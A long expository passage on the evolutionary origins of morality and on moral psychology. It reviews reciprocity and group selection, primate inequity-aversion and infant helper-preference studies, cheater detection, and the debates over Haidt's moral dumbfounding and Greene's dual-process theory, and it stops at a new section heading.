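Unrelated animals can benefit from *reciprocity*, which the biologist Robert Trivers analysed in 1971. Suppose that with each favour the giver loses 1 unit of benefit and the recipient gains 3. Two animals that trade favours each gain 2 per round. A cheat that accepts a favour and gives nothing back gains 3, but only once, because its partner then stops helping. If there is always a 50% chance of another round, honest partners can expect two rounds and a total gain of 4 each, which is more than the cheat gains. If the chance is only 20%, they can expect 1.25 rounds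 and a gain of 2.5, which is less. Reciprocity therefore works best among animals that meet often and can tell who has cheated them.

Reputation can make helping worthwhile even between people who may never meet again. If a man helps a stranger and others hear about it, they may help him later. People also choose whom to hunt with, trade with and marry, which favours those who make good partners. Biologists call this *partner choice*. People who really care about others are usually better at seeming caring than people who pretend, so partner choice may have favoured real concern. But this effect depends on how well people can judge each other's motives.

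Biologists have argued much more about *group selection*. Darwin thought that communities with the most sympathetic members "would flourish best, and rear the greatest number of offspring". But selfish members of such a community enjoy its benefits without helping to provide them. A numerical example shows how helpfulness might still spread. Suppose that everyone has two children, plus up to five more depending on the share of helpers in the group, that each helper has one fewer child as a result of helping, and that children take after their parents.

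| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Helpers at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Children per helper | 5 | 2 | |
| Children per non-helper | 6 | 3 | |
| Helpers among the children | 400 of 520 (77%) | 40 of 280 (14%) | 440 of 800 (55%) |

Helpers become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the whole population, because group A grows much faster. If the groups stay separate, though, non-helpers will keep gaining in both and eventually take over. Helpers keep their advantage only if something keeps bringing them together, such as people moving away from selfish neighbours.

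It is hard to find out whether early human life was like that. Richard Dawkins wrote in 1976 that the group selectionists of the previous decade had got their biology "totally and utterly wrong". The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson later defended a more careful version of group selection. Many biologists now think that kin selection and group selection are largely equivalent ways of calculating the same effects, since both depend on helpers mostly benefiting other helpers. Scholars also dispute what Darwin thought. Hale notes that some take his groups to have been made up largely of relatives, and that people on each side of the modern debate claim his support.

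### Moral judgement as an adaptation

These theories explain why animals help each other, and some explain why people care about each other. But caring about someone is different from thinking that one ought to help him. The philosopher Richard Joyce argues that natural selection also favoured thinking that one ought to help. A man who shares his food only because he likes his neighbour may stop when the neighbour annoys him. If he also thinks that he has to share and would deserve blame for refusing, he is more likely to carry on, and over the years he may gain more from being reliable than he loses.

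The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a three-stage history of morality proposed by the philosopher Philip Kitcher. In the first stage, our ancestors lived in mixed groups like those of chimpanzees, where weaker animals did better by forming coalitions. They couldn't calculate which alliances would benefit them, so selection gave them a blind tendency to respond to what a potential ally wanted. This altruism was fragile. Selfish impulses kept breaking it down, and the animals had to spend a lot of time making peace, as chimpanzees do when they groom each other for much longer than hygiene requires.

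In the second stage, human ancestors became able to make and follow rules, backed by guilt and resentment. An individual who felt bound by a rule could keep to an alliance even when tempted to break it, and gained a reputation as a good partner. Groups could then grow larger and spend less time repairing alliances. In the third stage, which lasted thousands of years, culture turned these simple rules into the moral codes people have now.

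The psychologist Michael Tomasello centres his account of how morality evolved on joint activity. He thinks early humans came to depend on foraging together. If two people hunt an antelope, one may drive it towards the other, who waits with a spear, and next week they may swap. Each therefore knows what the driver has to do, whoever the driver is, and can fairly complain if the other doesn't do it. Each can also see that the same complaint would be fair if he let his partner down. Tomasello thinks larger groups later extended such standards to all their members.

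### Moral judgement as a by-product of intelligence

The biologist Francisco Ayala accepted that natural selection produced human intelligence but denied that it favoured moral judgement for its own sake. He thought that people make moral judgements because they can do three things:

- foresee the consequences of their actions
- make value judgements, ranking some things as better than others
- choose between courses of action.

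Foresight, value judgment and choice are all useful outside morality. A toolmaker has to foresee what a sharp edge will do, judge one flint better than another and decide which to use. Ayala thought that any creature intelligent enough to do this will also judge actions right or wrong, and that natural selection needn't have favoured moral judgment separately. He thought that particular moral codes come mostly from culture.

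The second condition is the hardest to explain by intelligence alone. Someone can judge that one knife is better than another without caring whether it is used to hurt anyone. Barry Minkow could foresee consequences, rank outcomes and choose between them, and he put his film ahead of his parishioners' savings. Ayala could answer that he was explaining only the capacity to make moral judgements, which Minkow had. But a creature that ranked everything by its own convenience would also meet all three conditions, and it isn't obvious that it would ever think of anything as wrong.

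Other philosophers reject the adaptation account without relying so heavily on intelligence. Jesse Prinz thinks people build moral rules from emotions and abilities that evolved for other purposes. Edouard Machery and Ron Mallon find it plausible that selection favoured a general capacity to follow norms, including norms about food and dress, but see little evidence that it favoured moral judgement specifically.

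Darwin's account falls between the two. He thought that selection had favoured the social instincts, but that a conscience would follow once an animal with those instincts became intelligent enough, so conscience looks like a by-product. He differs from Ayala over what an animal needs besides intelligence to become moral. Darwin believed that tigers feel sympathy for their own cubs and for no other animal. On his account, a tiger with a human intellect might feel remorse about neglecting a cub, but it would have no conscience about other tigers. Ayala's conditions don't mention sympathy, so they seem to allow the tiger a full moral code.

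### Moral thinking as something people learn

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks that people learn normative thinking, or thinking about what people ought to do, from each other, as they learn to read. She calls such skills "cognitive gadgets". As Fair and Fasko explain, she allows that children inherit a "starter kit" with three parts: an unusually sociable temperament, a tendency from birth to attend to faces and voices, and powerful general mechanisms for learning, memory and self-control. Children then build new ways of thinking, including normative thinking, through years of dealing with adults and other children. Fair and Fasko add that some people may never acquire a particular gadget, or may acquire a faulty one.

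The three accounts lead to different expectations:

| | If an adaptation | If a by-product of intelligence | If learned from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small children | Show early signs with little teaching | Improve as their general reasoning does | Depend on how adults treat and teach them |
| Different societies | Share some basic features | All make moral judgements, with varied content | May differ even in how people think about norms |
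| Brain damage | Can harm moral thinking and spare other reasoning | Harms both together | Harms whatever learning or stored skill it affects |

None of these tests is decisive. An adaptation may need teaching to develop, as language does. A universal trait could be a by-product of intelligence, if every society has intelligent people, or a skill that every society needs. Prinz's version also predicts that damage to the emotions would affect morality, regardless of any change in intelligence.

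### Unequal pay for monkeys

In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported an experiment that many people took as evidence of a sense of fairness in monkeys. *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Two capuchins sat side by side, and each in turn received a small rock that it could hand back for food. They usually cooperated when both got cucumber. When one got a grape instead, the other more often refused to take part, whether its partner had handed back a rock for the grape or done nothing.

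But the monkeys also refused more often when the experimenter put a grape in an empty cage next door. They may have refused the cucumber just because they could see a grape. Some later experiments failed to repeat the result, while others added controls and still found it. Brosnan and colleagues reported a similar effect in chimpanzees in 2005. Bräuer, Call and Tomasello (2006), in *Are apes really inequity averse?*, added further controls to that experiment and found that apes turned down less food when a partner got something better.

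Engelmann, Clift and colleagues (2017), in *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task*, suggested that chimpanzees may refuse food because they are disappointed in a person who could have treated them better, rather than because another chimpanzee gets better food. To test this, they always gave the chimpanzee the worse food and varied whether a person or a machine handed it out and whether another chimpanzee was there to get the better food. The chimpanzees refused more often when a person served them, but the presence of another chimpanzee made them no more likely to refuse. In a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology (2017), Engelmann still called such expectations of a partner an important step towards a human moral sense.

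This explanation doesn't fit all other animals. Unrewarded dogs kept working for longer when alone than when a partner was rewarded, according to the review *Inequity aversion in dogs*. Radovanović and colleagues tested six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo. They pooled the results of their token experiment with those of an earlier one, for a total of nine animals, and found that the odds of a bonobo handing over its token were 3.25 times as high when both got the same food. They then repeated Engelmann's design, and the bonobos refused most often when a machine served them and a partner got the better food. This looks like a response to inequality, but only three bonobos took part in the machine version. When a person served the food, the partner made no such difference, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

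*No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) combined studies of 18 species and found no overall sign that animals object to unequal rewards. Bonobos may be an exception, but the evidence for that comes from a handful of zoo animals, too few to outweigh that result.

This matters most to people who trace the human sense of fairness directly to other primates, as Brosnan and de Waal do. It does little to distinguish between the other accounts. Even a monkey that clearly resented unequal rewards would not have shown that it thought the arrangement *wrong*, and Joyce, Prinz and Heyes can all accept that such feelings came before moral judgement.

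Tomasello's theory predicts more specifically that working together should change how humans share but not how apes do. Three-year-olds share more equally when they have earned something together, while one study found that chimpanzees share about as much whether or not they have cooperated. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* objects that the chimpanzees in that study begged more after cooperating and so got more, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. It adds that chimpanzees beg mainly from their friends, so pairs chosen by experimenters may not behave normally. The children's behaviour fits Tomasello's view, but also Heyes's, since most three-year-olds have heard a great deal about sharing.

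### Whether babies prefer helpers

Babies have had less time to learn than older children, so researchers have tested them too. In a 2007 study by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues, babies watched one character help another and a third character hinder it. When the babies could then reach for either the helper or the hinderer, most reached for the helper. In a later version, a puppet dropped its ball, a second puppet gave it back and a third took it away. Five-month-olds reached for the puppet that gave the ball back, and three-month-olds looked longer at that puppet.

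The finding has been hard to repeat. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, got detailed advice from Hamlin on how to run the experiment, but only 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper, the number expected by chance. The ManyBabies consortium, which organises joint experiments on infants, then tried at a much larger scale, with Hamlin among the researchers. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) report in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that 37 laboratories using the same method did not find the expected preference. They say it is hard to tell whether babies have no such preference, the method was poor at revealing it, or something else interfered, such as the pandemic.

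In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) have since used the ball story and found a preference for helpers. They tested 141 babies in three experiments over video calls. In the first, the babies looked more at a puppet that always helped than at one that always hindered. When a puppet behaved out of character once in five times, the results were mixed or showed no preference. Woo and colleagues also cite an analysis of the combined research that finds an overall preference for helpers even when failed replications are included.

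Babies probably have some preference for helpers, but it seems weaker than the first studies suggested and seems to depend on the method. If it appears at three months, babies can hardly have reasoned their way to it and have had little time to learn it, which suggests that it is inherited. But a baby may like a helper without judging that anyone has done wrong, just as adults can like generous people without thinking that generosity is a duty. On the by-product account, the preference could be one of the feelings that intelligence later works on. Heyes's starter kit is compatible with some early social biases, although a preference for helpers would be more specific than anything in her list.

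### Detecting cheats

Reciprocity works only if animals can detect those who don't return favours. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby therefore predicted that people would have a specialised ability to do this, separate from general intelligence.

Cosmides and Tooby (2004), in *Knowing Thyself*, describe testing the idea with a logic puzzle. The rule is "If a person has Ebbinghaus disease, then that person is forgetful". Each of four cards represents a patient, with one side showing whether the patient has the disease and the other showing whether the patient is forgetful. The visible sides read "has the disease", "does not have it", "forgetful" and "not forgetful". The task is to choose the cards that must be turned over to see whether any patient breaks the rule. The correct choices are "has the disease" and "not forgetful", because only a patient who has the disease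 and isn't forgetful would break it. Between 5% and 30% of people get puzzles of this kind right.

The rule "If you borrow my car, then fill up the tank with gas" has the same logic, but 65 to 80% of people solve puzzles like this. They check the person who borrowed the car and the person who didn't fill the tank. Familiarity doesn't seem to explain this, because people do just as well with an invented rule that a man must have a tattoo on his face before he eats cassava root, as long as the story presents cassava as a treat.

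Most people look for cheating even when formal logic requires checking something else, so they are not simply reasoning more logically. Suppose I offer, "If I give you $100, then you give me your watch". To find out whether I cheated, you should check the cards for whether I took the watch and whether I failed to pay. But the rule is logically broken only if I paid and got no watch, so formal logic requires checking the other two cards.

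People are not equally good at spotting violations of all rules about what is allowed. They do well with "If you are to go out at night, you must tie a small rock to your ankle", but badly when the same requirement applies to taking out the garbage, which nobody regards as a benefit. They also do no better than usual when a violation could only be an innocent mistake. Villagers in the Ecuadorian Amazon who live by hunting and gardening show the same skill as people in industrial countries, so it doesn't come from living in a market economy.

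Cosmides and Tooby's strongest evidence comes from R.M., a patient with extensive brain damage. In puzzles of the same form and difficulty, he could still detect people who broke safety rules, such as rules about protective clothing, but he was much worse at detecting cheats. If a single general ability handled both kinds of puzzle, the damage should have affected both.

Dan Sperber and colleagues explained the results differently, arguing that people choose the right cards whenever the wording makes the important case stand out, whether or not anyone is cheating. Cosmides and Tooby reply that no rival theory accounts for all the findings together. R.M.'s case is hard to explain with Sperber's theory, but he is one patient with widespread brain damage, and adults can also lose skills they learned. For example, strokes sometimes destroy a person's ability to read but leave their speech intact,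 though reading is not an adaptation.

The puzzles count against the idea that general intelligence alone explains how people reason about exchange. They are less useful for distinguishing an evolved skill from one that children everywhere learn by trading favours. They also test only whether people recognise cheating, which a swindler needs to do as well, and not whether they think it wrong.

The patients with very early damage to the prefrontal cortex are a more direct test of where moral judgement comes from. They never learned moral rules, despite having normal intelligence. If foresight, value judgements and choice were enough for moral judgement, and normal intelligence supplied all three, these patients should have learned the rules. Ayala could reply that the damage impaired their foresight or their ability to make value judgements in ways that intelligence tests miss. Joyce could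 say that it destroyed an evolved capacity for moral judgement, and Heyes could say that it destroyed part of the starter kit for learning one. The patients' failure to respond to punishment fits Heyes's explanation especially well, because children learn many of their first rules by being told off.

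## Do people reason their way to moral judgements?

If people inherit some of their moral feelings, they may judge right and wrong mostly by feeling. For much of the late twentieth century, psychologists assumed that people mostly reasoned. The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg asked people whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that might save his dying wife. He sorted the reasoning in their answers into six stages of increasing sophistication, and thought that children moved up as they learned to see things from other people's point of view. He accepted that feelings play a part, but thought people decide by reasoning.

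Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argued that people usually reach the verdict first and do the reasoning afterwards.

### Haidt's social intuitionist model

Haidt defines a *moral intuition* as a verdict that appears in someone's mind suddenly, with a feeling of approval or disapproval, and without any awareness of steps leading to it. Moral reasoning takes effort, and the person is conscious of at least some of its steps. Suppose Anna hears that Robert has been reading her friend's diary. Haidt's model has six links:

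1. Anna feels at once that Robert behaved badly, and that feeling produces her judgement.
2. Someone asks her why, and she looks for arguments that support the judgement she has already made.
3. She puts her arguments to Robert's brother. If they persuade him, Haidt thinks, it is because they trigger a new intuition in him, perhaps by making him imagine someone reading his own diary.
4. Other friends side with Anna without hearing any argument, because people tend to agree with those they like.
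5. Occasionally, someone reasons to a verdict by logic alone and overrides the first intuition. Haidt expects this mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has attention to spare.
6. Someone thinking alone may imagine being Robert, and so have a second intuition that conflicts with the first. The stronger one may win, or the person may use a principle to choose between them.

Haidt thinks the first four links account for most moral judgement. He allows that private reasoning sometimes changes people's minds, especially philosophers', but thinks this is rare. In his view, reasoning matters mostly when people do it with each other. He is describing how people judge, not how they should, and he cites evidence that following moral intuitions can lead to disastrous public policy.

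Haidt compares the typical reasoner to a lawyer building a case, not a judge looking for the truth. In one study he cites, students with strong opinions about the death penalty read research on both sides, accepted the findings they liked and looked hard for faults in the others. He also reinterprets an older finding that people who believe life begins at conception usually oppose abortion. The belief may lead them to oppose abortion, or they may feel that abortion is wrong and adopt the belief to justify the feeling.

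Studies like these show that people defend verdicts they already hold, but they don't show how people reached those verdicts. Much of Haidt's evidence also came from research on other kinds of judgement, and he offered his model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact.

### Julie and Mark

Haidt's best-known evidence comes from a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday together. They decide to have sex once, using two forms of contraception. They both enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards.

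Haidt, Fredrik Bjorklund and Scott Murphy interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia in a study they never published in a journal. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the students heard this story, the Heinz dilemma and a story about cannibalism. The researchers also asked them to drink juice that a sterilised cockroach had been in, and to sign a document giving the experimenter their souls after death. The interviewer then argued against any reasons the students gave. If a student mentioned birth defects, for example, the interviewer pointed to the contraception.

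At first, 20% of the students said what Julie and Mark did was all right. By the end 32% did, so about two-thirds still didn't accept it. Many said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Haidt and his colleagues called this *moral dumbfounding*. *Moral Dumbfounding* describes a follow-up experiment in which they gave people another mental task at the same time. People became dumbfounded more often, but their verdicts stayed the same. If they had reached those verdicts by careful reasoning, the distraction should have changed some of them.

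Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students did have reasons and that the interview discouraged them from giving those reasons. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was, on a scale from 0 to 100. These students readily believed that the pair would keep their secret (an average of 83), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that nobody would suffer bad consequences (20).

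Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students much as Haidt's team had. Twenty-one disapproved, and none changed their minds. Fifteen of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, so they looked dumbfounded. Yet all 21 then said they couldn't believe that there would be no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most explained that they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm was done.

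Some of the students' reasons didn't depend on harm being done. A woman who condemns a man for driving home drunk can still condemn him after hearing that he arrived safely. Other students appealed to a rule against incest.

In a third study, 53 students answered questions several weeks apart. Only 14 accepted both that Julie and Mark did no harm and that harmless acts aren't wrong, and four of those 14 had still said that what the pair did was not OK. When the researchers interviewed these four, one changed her verdict, one changed her principle, and one said he had meant only that society disapproves, which left one of the 53 students dumbfounded.

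This is a serious problem for Haidt's interpretation of the interviews, but it doesn't show that the students reasoned their way to their verdicts. Royzman and colleagues allow that people may have expected harm because they already felt the act was wrong, so we don't know whether the students' reasons came before their verdicts.

### Dumbfounding in other countries

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, repeated the interviews with four stories. People admitted they had no reason 17% of the time, and another 9% of responses were bare assertions such as "it's just wrong". In a computer version, 20% of college students and 16% of online participants admitted they had no reason. These rates are much lower than Haidt's two-thirds but much higher than one in 53.

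McHugh's group also thought that Royzman had excluded too many people, because someone may agree with a reason on a list without having used it. So in a 2020 study, they checked whether people could state the reason themselves and apply it consistently, and still found some dumbfounding.

In *Just wrong?* (2023), McHugh, Zhang and colleagues then tested people outside the West. After reading arguments against their verdict, participants could answer that nothing was wrong with the act, that it was wrong and they could give a reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. The table shows how many gave the last answer. The third group came mostly from the Middle East and North Africa, and the researchers gave them two less offensive stories.

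| Story | China (42 people) | India (181) | Mostly Middle East and North Africa (253) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Heinz steals the drug | 19% | 11% | 12% |
| Someone pushes a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley and save five people | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| Brother and sister have sex | 17% | 18% | |
| Laboratory assistant eats meat from a discarded corpse | 31% | 24% | |
| Family eats its dead dog | | | 16% |
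| Man breaks a promise to his dying mother | | | 9% |

Some of these people may have said they had no reason just to save effort, because anyone who claimed to have one had to type it on the next page. But at least as many people were dumbfounded by the bridge story as by the incest story, even though most people can see a possible reason not to push a man to his death. So dumbfounding probably isn't just a reaction to disgusting taboos.

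McHugh and colleagues suggest that people learn to class acts as wrong much as they learn other categories, by repeatedly treating them as wrong. People rarely discuss taboos, so they may never have heard or thought of a reason why a taboo act is wrong. How well they can explain a judgement also seems to depend on what they are judging, since Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were better at explaining what was wrong with a person who did something harmless but offensive than what was wrong with the act.

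### Greene's two processes

The bridge story comes from philosophers, who usually pair it with a second case. In the *switch* case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a siding, where it will kill one. In the *footbridge* case, the only way to save the five is to push a very large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both actions kill one person and save five, but people are more willing to pull the lever than to push the man.

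Joshua Greene and colleagues thought the difference was emotional. According to their *dual-process theory*, the thought of pushing someone to his death provokes a quick negative feeling, while slower reasoning, based on the number of lives saved, favours pushing. The thought of pulling the lever provokes much less feeling, so people usually follow the reasoning. Greene has used the theory to argue that people should trust some of their moral intuitions less.

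Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, describe the brain-imaging studies behind the theory. In 2001, Greene's team measured people's brain activity while they judged whether various actions were appropriate. Some dilemmas were "personal", like the footbridge case, and others "impersonal", like the switch case. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in several regions that researchers then associated with emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead. Impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in regions associated with *working memory*, which holds information in mind while a person uses it.

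People were also slow to call personal violations appropriate, as if they had to overcome a feeling first. But Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed these response times in 2009 and found that the effect came from a few dilemmas in which almost everyone quickly rejected the action.

In 2004, Greene's team compared people's brain activity when they gave different verdicts on moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill a crying baby to save a group of townspeople. When people approved of such acts, they showed more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which researchers associate with abstract reasoning and self-control. Difficult dilemmas also produced more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which Greene interpreted as a sign of conflict between emotion and reasoning.

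Another team tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region important for emotion, and found them more willing than other people to approve of pushing the man. Greene took this to support his theory, since someone with a weaker feeling against pushing has less to overcome. The result also shows why approval of pushing is a poor measure of reasoning. As Patil et al. (2021) point out, a person can reach that verdict through better reasoning or through a weaker aversion to harming people.

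### Problems with the evidence for two processes

Quinlan and Cohen argue that the imaging results are much weaker evidence about moral judgement than Greene thought. The 2001 study compared types of dilemma, not the verdicts people gave. Interpreting it also requires inferring what people were doing mentally from which brain regions were active, and these regions have many functions. Those that Greene linked to emotion in 2001 are also active when people's minds wander and, according to later research, when they hold detailed information in mind. In 2004, one region associated with emotion was more active when people approved of sacrificing someone, the opposite of what a simple version of the theory predicts.

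Quinlan and Cohen's more basic objection is that researchers label a verdict by the reasoning it is supposed to reveal. When someone chooses to push, researchers call the judgement utilitarian and conclude that utilitarian reasoning produced it. But the person might have chosen at random or made a mistake. Someone else might refuse to push because she doubts that one man's body would stop a trolley. She would be thinking entirely about consequences, but researchers would count her answer as evidence of an emotional rule against killing.

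The critics are right that the theory makes few precise predictions, but their conclusion that nothing could show it to be false seems too strong. Greene would have found it hard to explain if the patients had been *less* willing to push.

One prediction is that thinking harder makes people pay more attention to consequences. According to *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, some studies have linked reasoning ability or a habit of deliberating to utilitarian verdicts, but others have not found the link. In January 2025, PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* reported research in which thinking about their reasons made people more sensitive to moral rules but no more sensitive to consequences. Someone who stops to think about the footbridge case may remember that the large man has rights, and considering those rights is as much reasoning as counting the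 five lives that could be saved.

### Model-free and model-based judgement

Some researchers now describe the two processes as different kinds of learning. Fair and Fasko quote a definition in which *model-based* judgement uses an estimate of what each action will cause and how good or bad those results are. *Model-free* judgement uses a value that past rewards or punishments have attached directly to the action.

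Suppose an adult tells a small girl off whenever she pushes another child, and each telling-off is worth −10 to her. The value she attaches to pushing starts at 0 and moves halfway towards −10 each time, falling to −5, then −7.5, then −8.75. A model-free judgement relies on this learned value, so years later the thought of pushing someone still feels bad to her, even if she has forgotten every telling-off and however much good the push would do.

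A model-based judgement of the footbridge case would depend on the expected consequences of each option. If each death counts as −10, pushing the man leads to −10 and doing nothing leads to −50, so pushing is better by 40. Pulling the lever has the same advantage, but it differs from pushing in that few people have been punished for it.

In a 2012 experiment, Fiery Cushman and colleagues asked people to do things that looked violent but were harmless, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter. Those who did so showed more physical signs of stress than people who only watched. They knew nobody would get hurt, so they seem to have been reacting to the action rather than its results.

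This version of the theory has an advantage over a contrast between emotion and reason, because both kinds of judgement depend on the person caring about something. The girl dislikes pushing, and anyone who counts the dead has to care that people die, as Hume would have insisted. But the sums don't determine how much weight her −8.75 should have against the advantage of 40. Quinlan and Cohen similarly complain that dual-process theory doesn't specify how the two processes compete.

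People may also learn from experience whether to follow moral rules or weigh costs and benefits. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, people faced a series of moral choices and saw how they turned out. They came to rely more on whichever approach had led to good outcomes. The effect was weaker on their judgements of what was right than on their choices, and in the second experiment there was no clear effect on judgements.

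### De Neys on fast and slow thinking

The psychologist Wim De Neys questions the idea that some answers come from fast thinking and others from slow thinking. He and Bence Bago gave people moral dilemmas and made them answer almost at once while remembering a pattern. They then showed them each dilemma again and let them take as long as they liked. Most of those who chose to sacrifice one person to save several in their final answer had already chosen that the first time, so they didn't need slow reasoning to correct an emotional first answer.

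*The Dual Process model* describes a revised theory that De Neys helped to develop. A person can have several intuitions at once, some stronger than others. On the footbridge, a man may immediately feel both that five deaths are worse than one and that he mustn't push anyone. If one intuition is much stronger, he goes with it, and any reasoning he does serves to justify it. If they are about equally strong, he is more likely to stop and think, which may change his answer.

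This is an improvement, because most adults hardly have to work out that five is more than one. It also allows for both reasoning that defends a judgement already made, as Haidt describes, and reasoning that changes the judgement. But to test the theory properly, researchers need a way to measure how strong each intuition is before they see which judgement people make.

### How much disgust affects judgement

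If feelings produce moral judgements directly, then giving people an irrelevant feeling should change their judgements. In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt tested this by hypnotising people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word. People judged wrongdoers in stories more harshly when the story contained the word. Some also disapproved of a student who was only choosing topics for discussion, and one explained that he seemed to be up to something. Other researchers used bad smells, dirty desks and bitter drinks to induce disgust.

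These effects now look very small. Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined more than 50 studies. *Moral judgment as information processing* reports that disgust made judgements harsher by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and that the effect disappeared after a correction for *publication bias*, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. If answers on a nine-point scale had a standard deviation of 2 points, 0.11 standard deviations would be about a fifth of a point. A group of laboratories later repeated the experiment with the bitter drink and found no effect.

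The philosopher Joshua May argues from results like these that emotions have little direct influence on moral judgement, and that they mainly change what people notice or believe. There is good evidence against the idea that any passing disgust makes people more moralistic, but the evidence against Haidt's main claim is weaker, because disgust at a bad smell is quite different from horror at what someone has done. People may also ignore a feeling when they know it comes from a smell.

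Royzman's results are more relevant here because the students in his study reported how disgusted they felt by Julie and Mark. Students who felt more disgusted disapproved more often. But disgust no longer clearly predicted the verdict once the researchers accounted for whether a student expected the relationship to suffer. Most experiments have also studied disgust, which people find harder to justify than anger; someone angry about a theft, for example, can usually say why.

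### Strong arguments and time to think

In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tested whether reasoning could change people's verdicts. In their first experiment, some people answered trick questions before reading moral dilemmas. In one well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who answered such questions first gave more utilitarian verdicts, apparently because the questions had made them more reflective.

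The second experiment used a story about incest like Haidt's. People read either a strong or a weak argument defending the incest. The strong argument was that people evolved an aversion to incest because it leads to birth defects, which contraception prevents. The weak one was that incest would increase love in the world. The strong argument persuaded more people than the weak one, but only when the researchers made them take time to reflect. Haidt's model can allow for persuasion, but it doesn't obviously explain why a *better* argument should need time to work.

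The first experiment hasn't held up well. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, part of a database of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the research. In one, the trick questions didn't make people's verdicts more utilitarian. That is a reason not to rely heavily on the second experiment, although it was the better test, because persuading someone with a good argument is more convincing evidence of reasoning than a general shift towards one kind of verdict.

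### Intuitions that people have learned

David Pizarro and Paul Bloom replied to Haidt in 2003 that a quick judgement can depend on earlier reasoning. Suppose a woman reads about factory farming, thinks about it for several months and stops eating meat. Ten years later she smells bacon and feels revolted before she has had time to think. She would not have this feeling without her earlier reasoning, but an experimenter who tested her then would find a fast, emotional judgement, and if she had forgotten the details of what she read, she might even seem dumbfounded.

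Pizarro and Bloom add that people can influence their future intuitions by choosing what to pay attention to. A man who knows he is unfair to beggars might make a point of talking to some. He can't decide to feel sympathy for them, but he is likely to feel it when they talk.

Peter Railton, a moral realist who accepts Hume's view of motivation, compares moral intuition with expertise. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say what she has noticed. Her feeling is fast, but years of seeing which patients recovered have trained it. Railton thinks people's feelings about how to treat each other can likewise contain a lot of knowledge about what tends to happen.

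He applies this to Julie and Mark by comparing them with siblings who play Russian roulette once, for fun, and come away unhurt and closer than before. Few people would say this was all right because nobody was harmed. The roulette players took a terrible risk for very little, and someone could see this immediately without being able to put it into words. Students who condemned Julie and Mark may also have been responding to a risk.

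Moral intuition is comparable to expertise where people find out when they are wrong. A nurse soon learns whether her patient got worse. But a man who feels uneasy about a mixed-race couple may avoid them and learn nothing, while his friends keep telling him he is right. His intuition will be as fast as the nurse's and feel just as certain. So learned intuitions still need checking, and people can do some of that checking by reasoning.

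### Feeling and reasoning in one judgement

Even researchers who began by emphasising intuition now usually think that reasoning matters too. *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) describes several mental systems that contribute to moral judgement, some automatic and some conscious.

Some of the principles behind people's judgements are easier for them to state than others. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) studied three:

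- It is worse to harm someone by acting than by failing to act.
- It is worse to harm someone as a means to a goal than as a side effect.
- It is worse to harm someone through physical contact than without it.

People's verdicts followed all three principles, but when explaining them, people generally mentioned only the first and third. The second helps distinguish the two trolley cases. The man on the bridge is the means of stopping the trolley, whereas the death of the man on the siding is a side effect of a plan that would work just as well without him. People can use this principle without knowing it, much as they can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without knowing the rule. A judgement can therefore follow a principle even when the person can't give a reason for it, although that inability suggests they didn't reach the judgement by consciously applying one.

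Evolved feelings probably also affect judgements without people noticing. In 2003 Debra Lieberman and colleagues found that the longer people had lived with a sibling of the other sex while growing up, the more strongly they condemned incest between other siblings. A likely explanation is that growing up together triggers an evolved aversion to sex with siblings, which also influences how people judge incest between others. Hardly anyone would give the time they lived with their own sibling as a reason for condemning Julie and Mark.

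Reasons can change feelings as well. Suppose a man is furious with his sister for moving their mother into a care home. Then he learns that their mother asked to go, and his anger fades. Haidt would say that the news triggered a new intuition, and he may be right. But the news changed the man's feelings because it was relevant to whether his sister had done wrong. He would have stayed angry if he had learned only that the home had a large car park. So the news could act through his feelings and still be a good reason. The news also had this effect only because he already cared what his mother wanted. If he hadn't, he could have understood the news and stayed just as angry.

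## Do evolutionary origins discredit moral beliefs?

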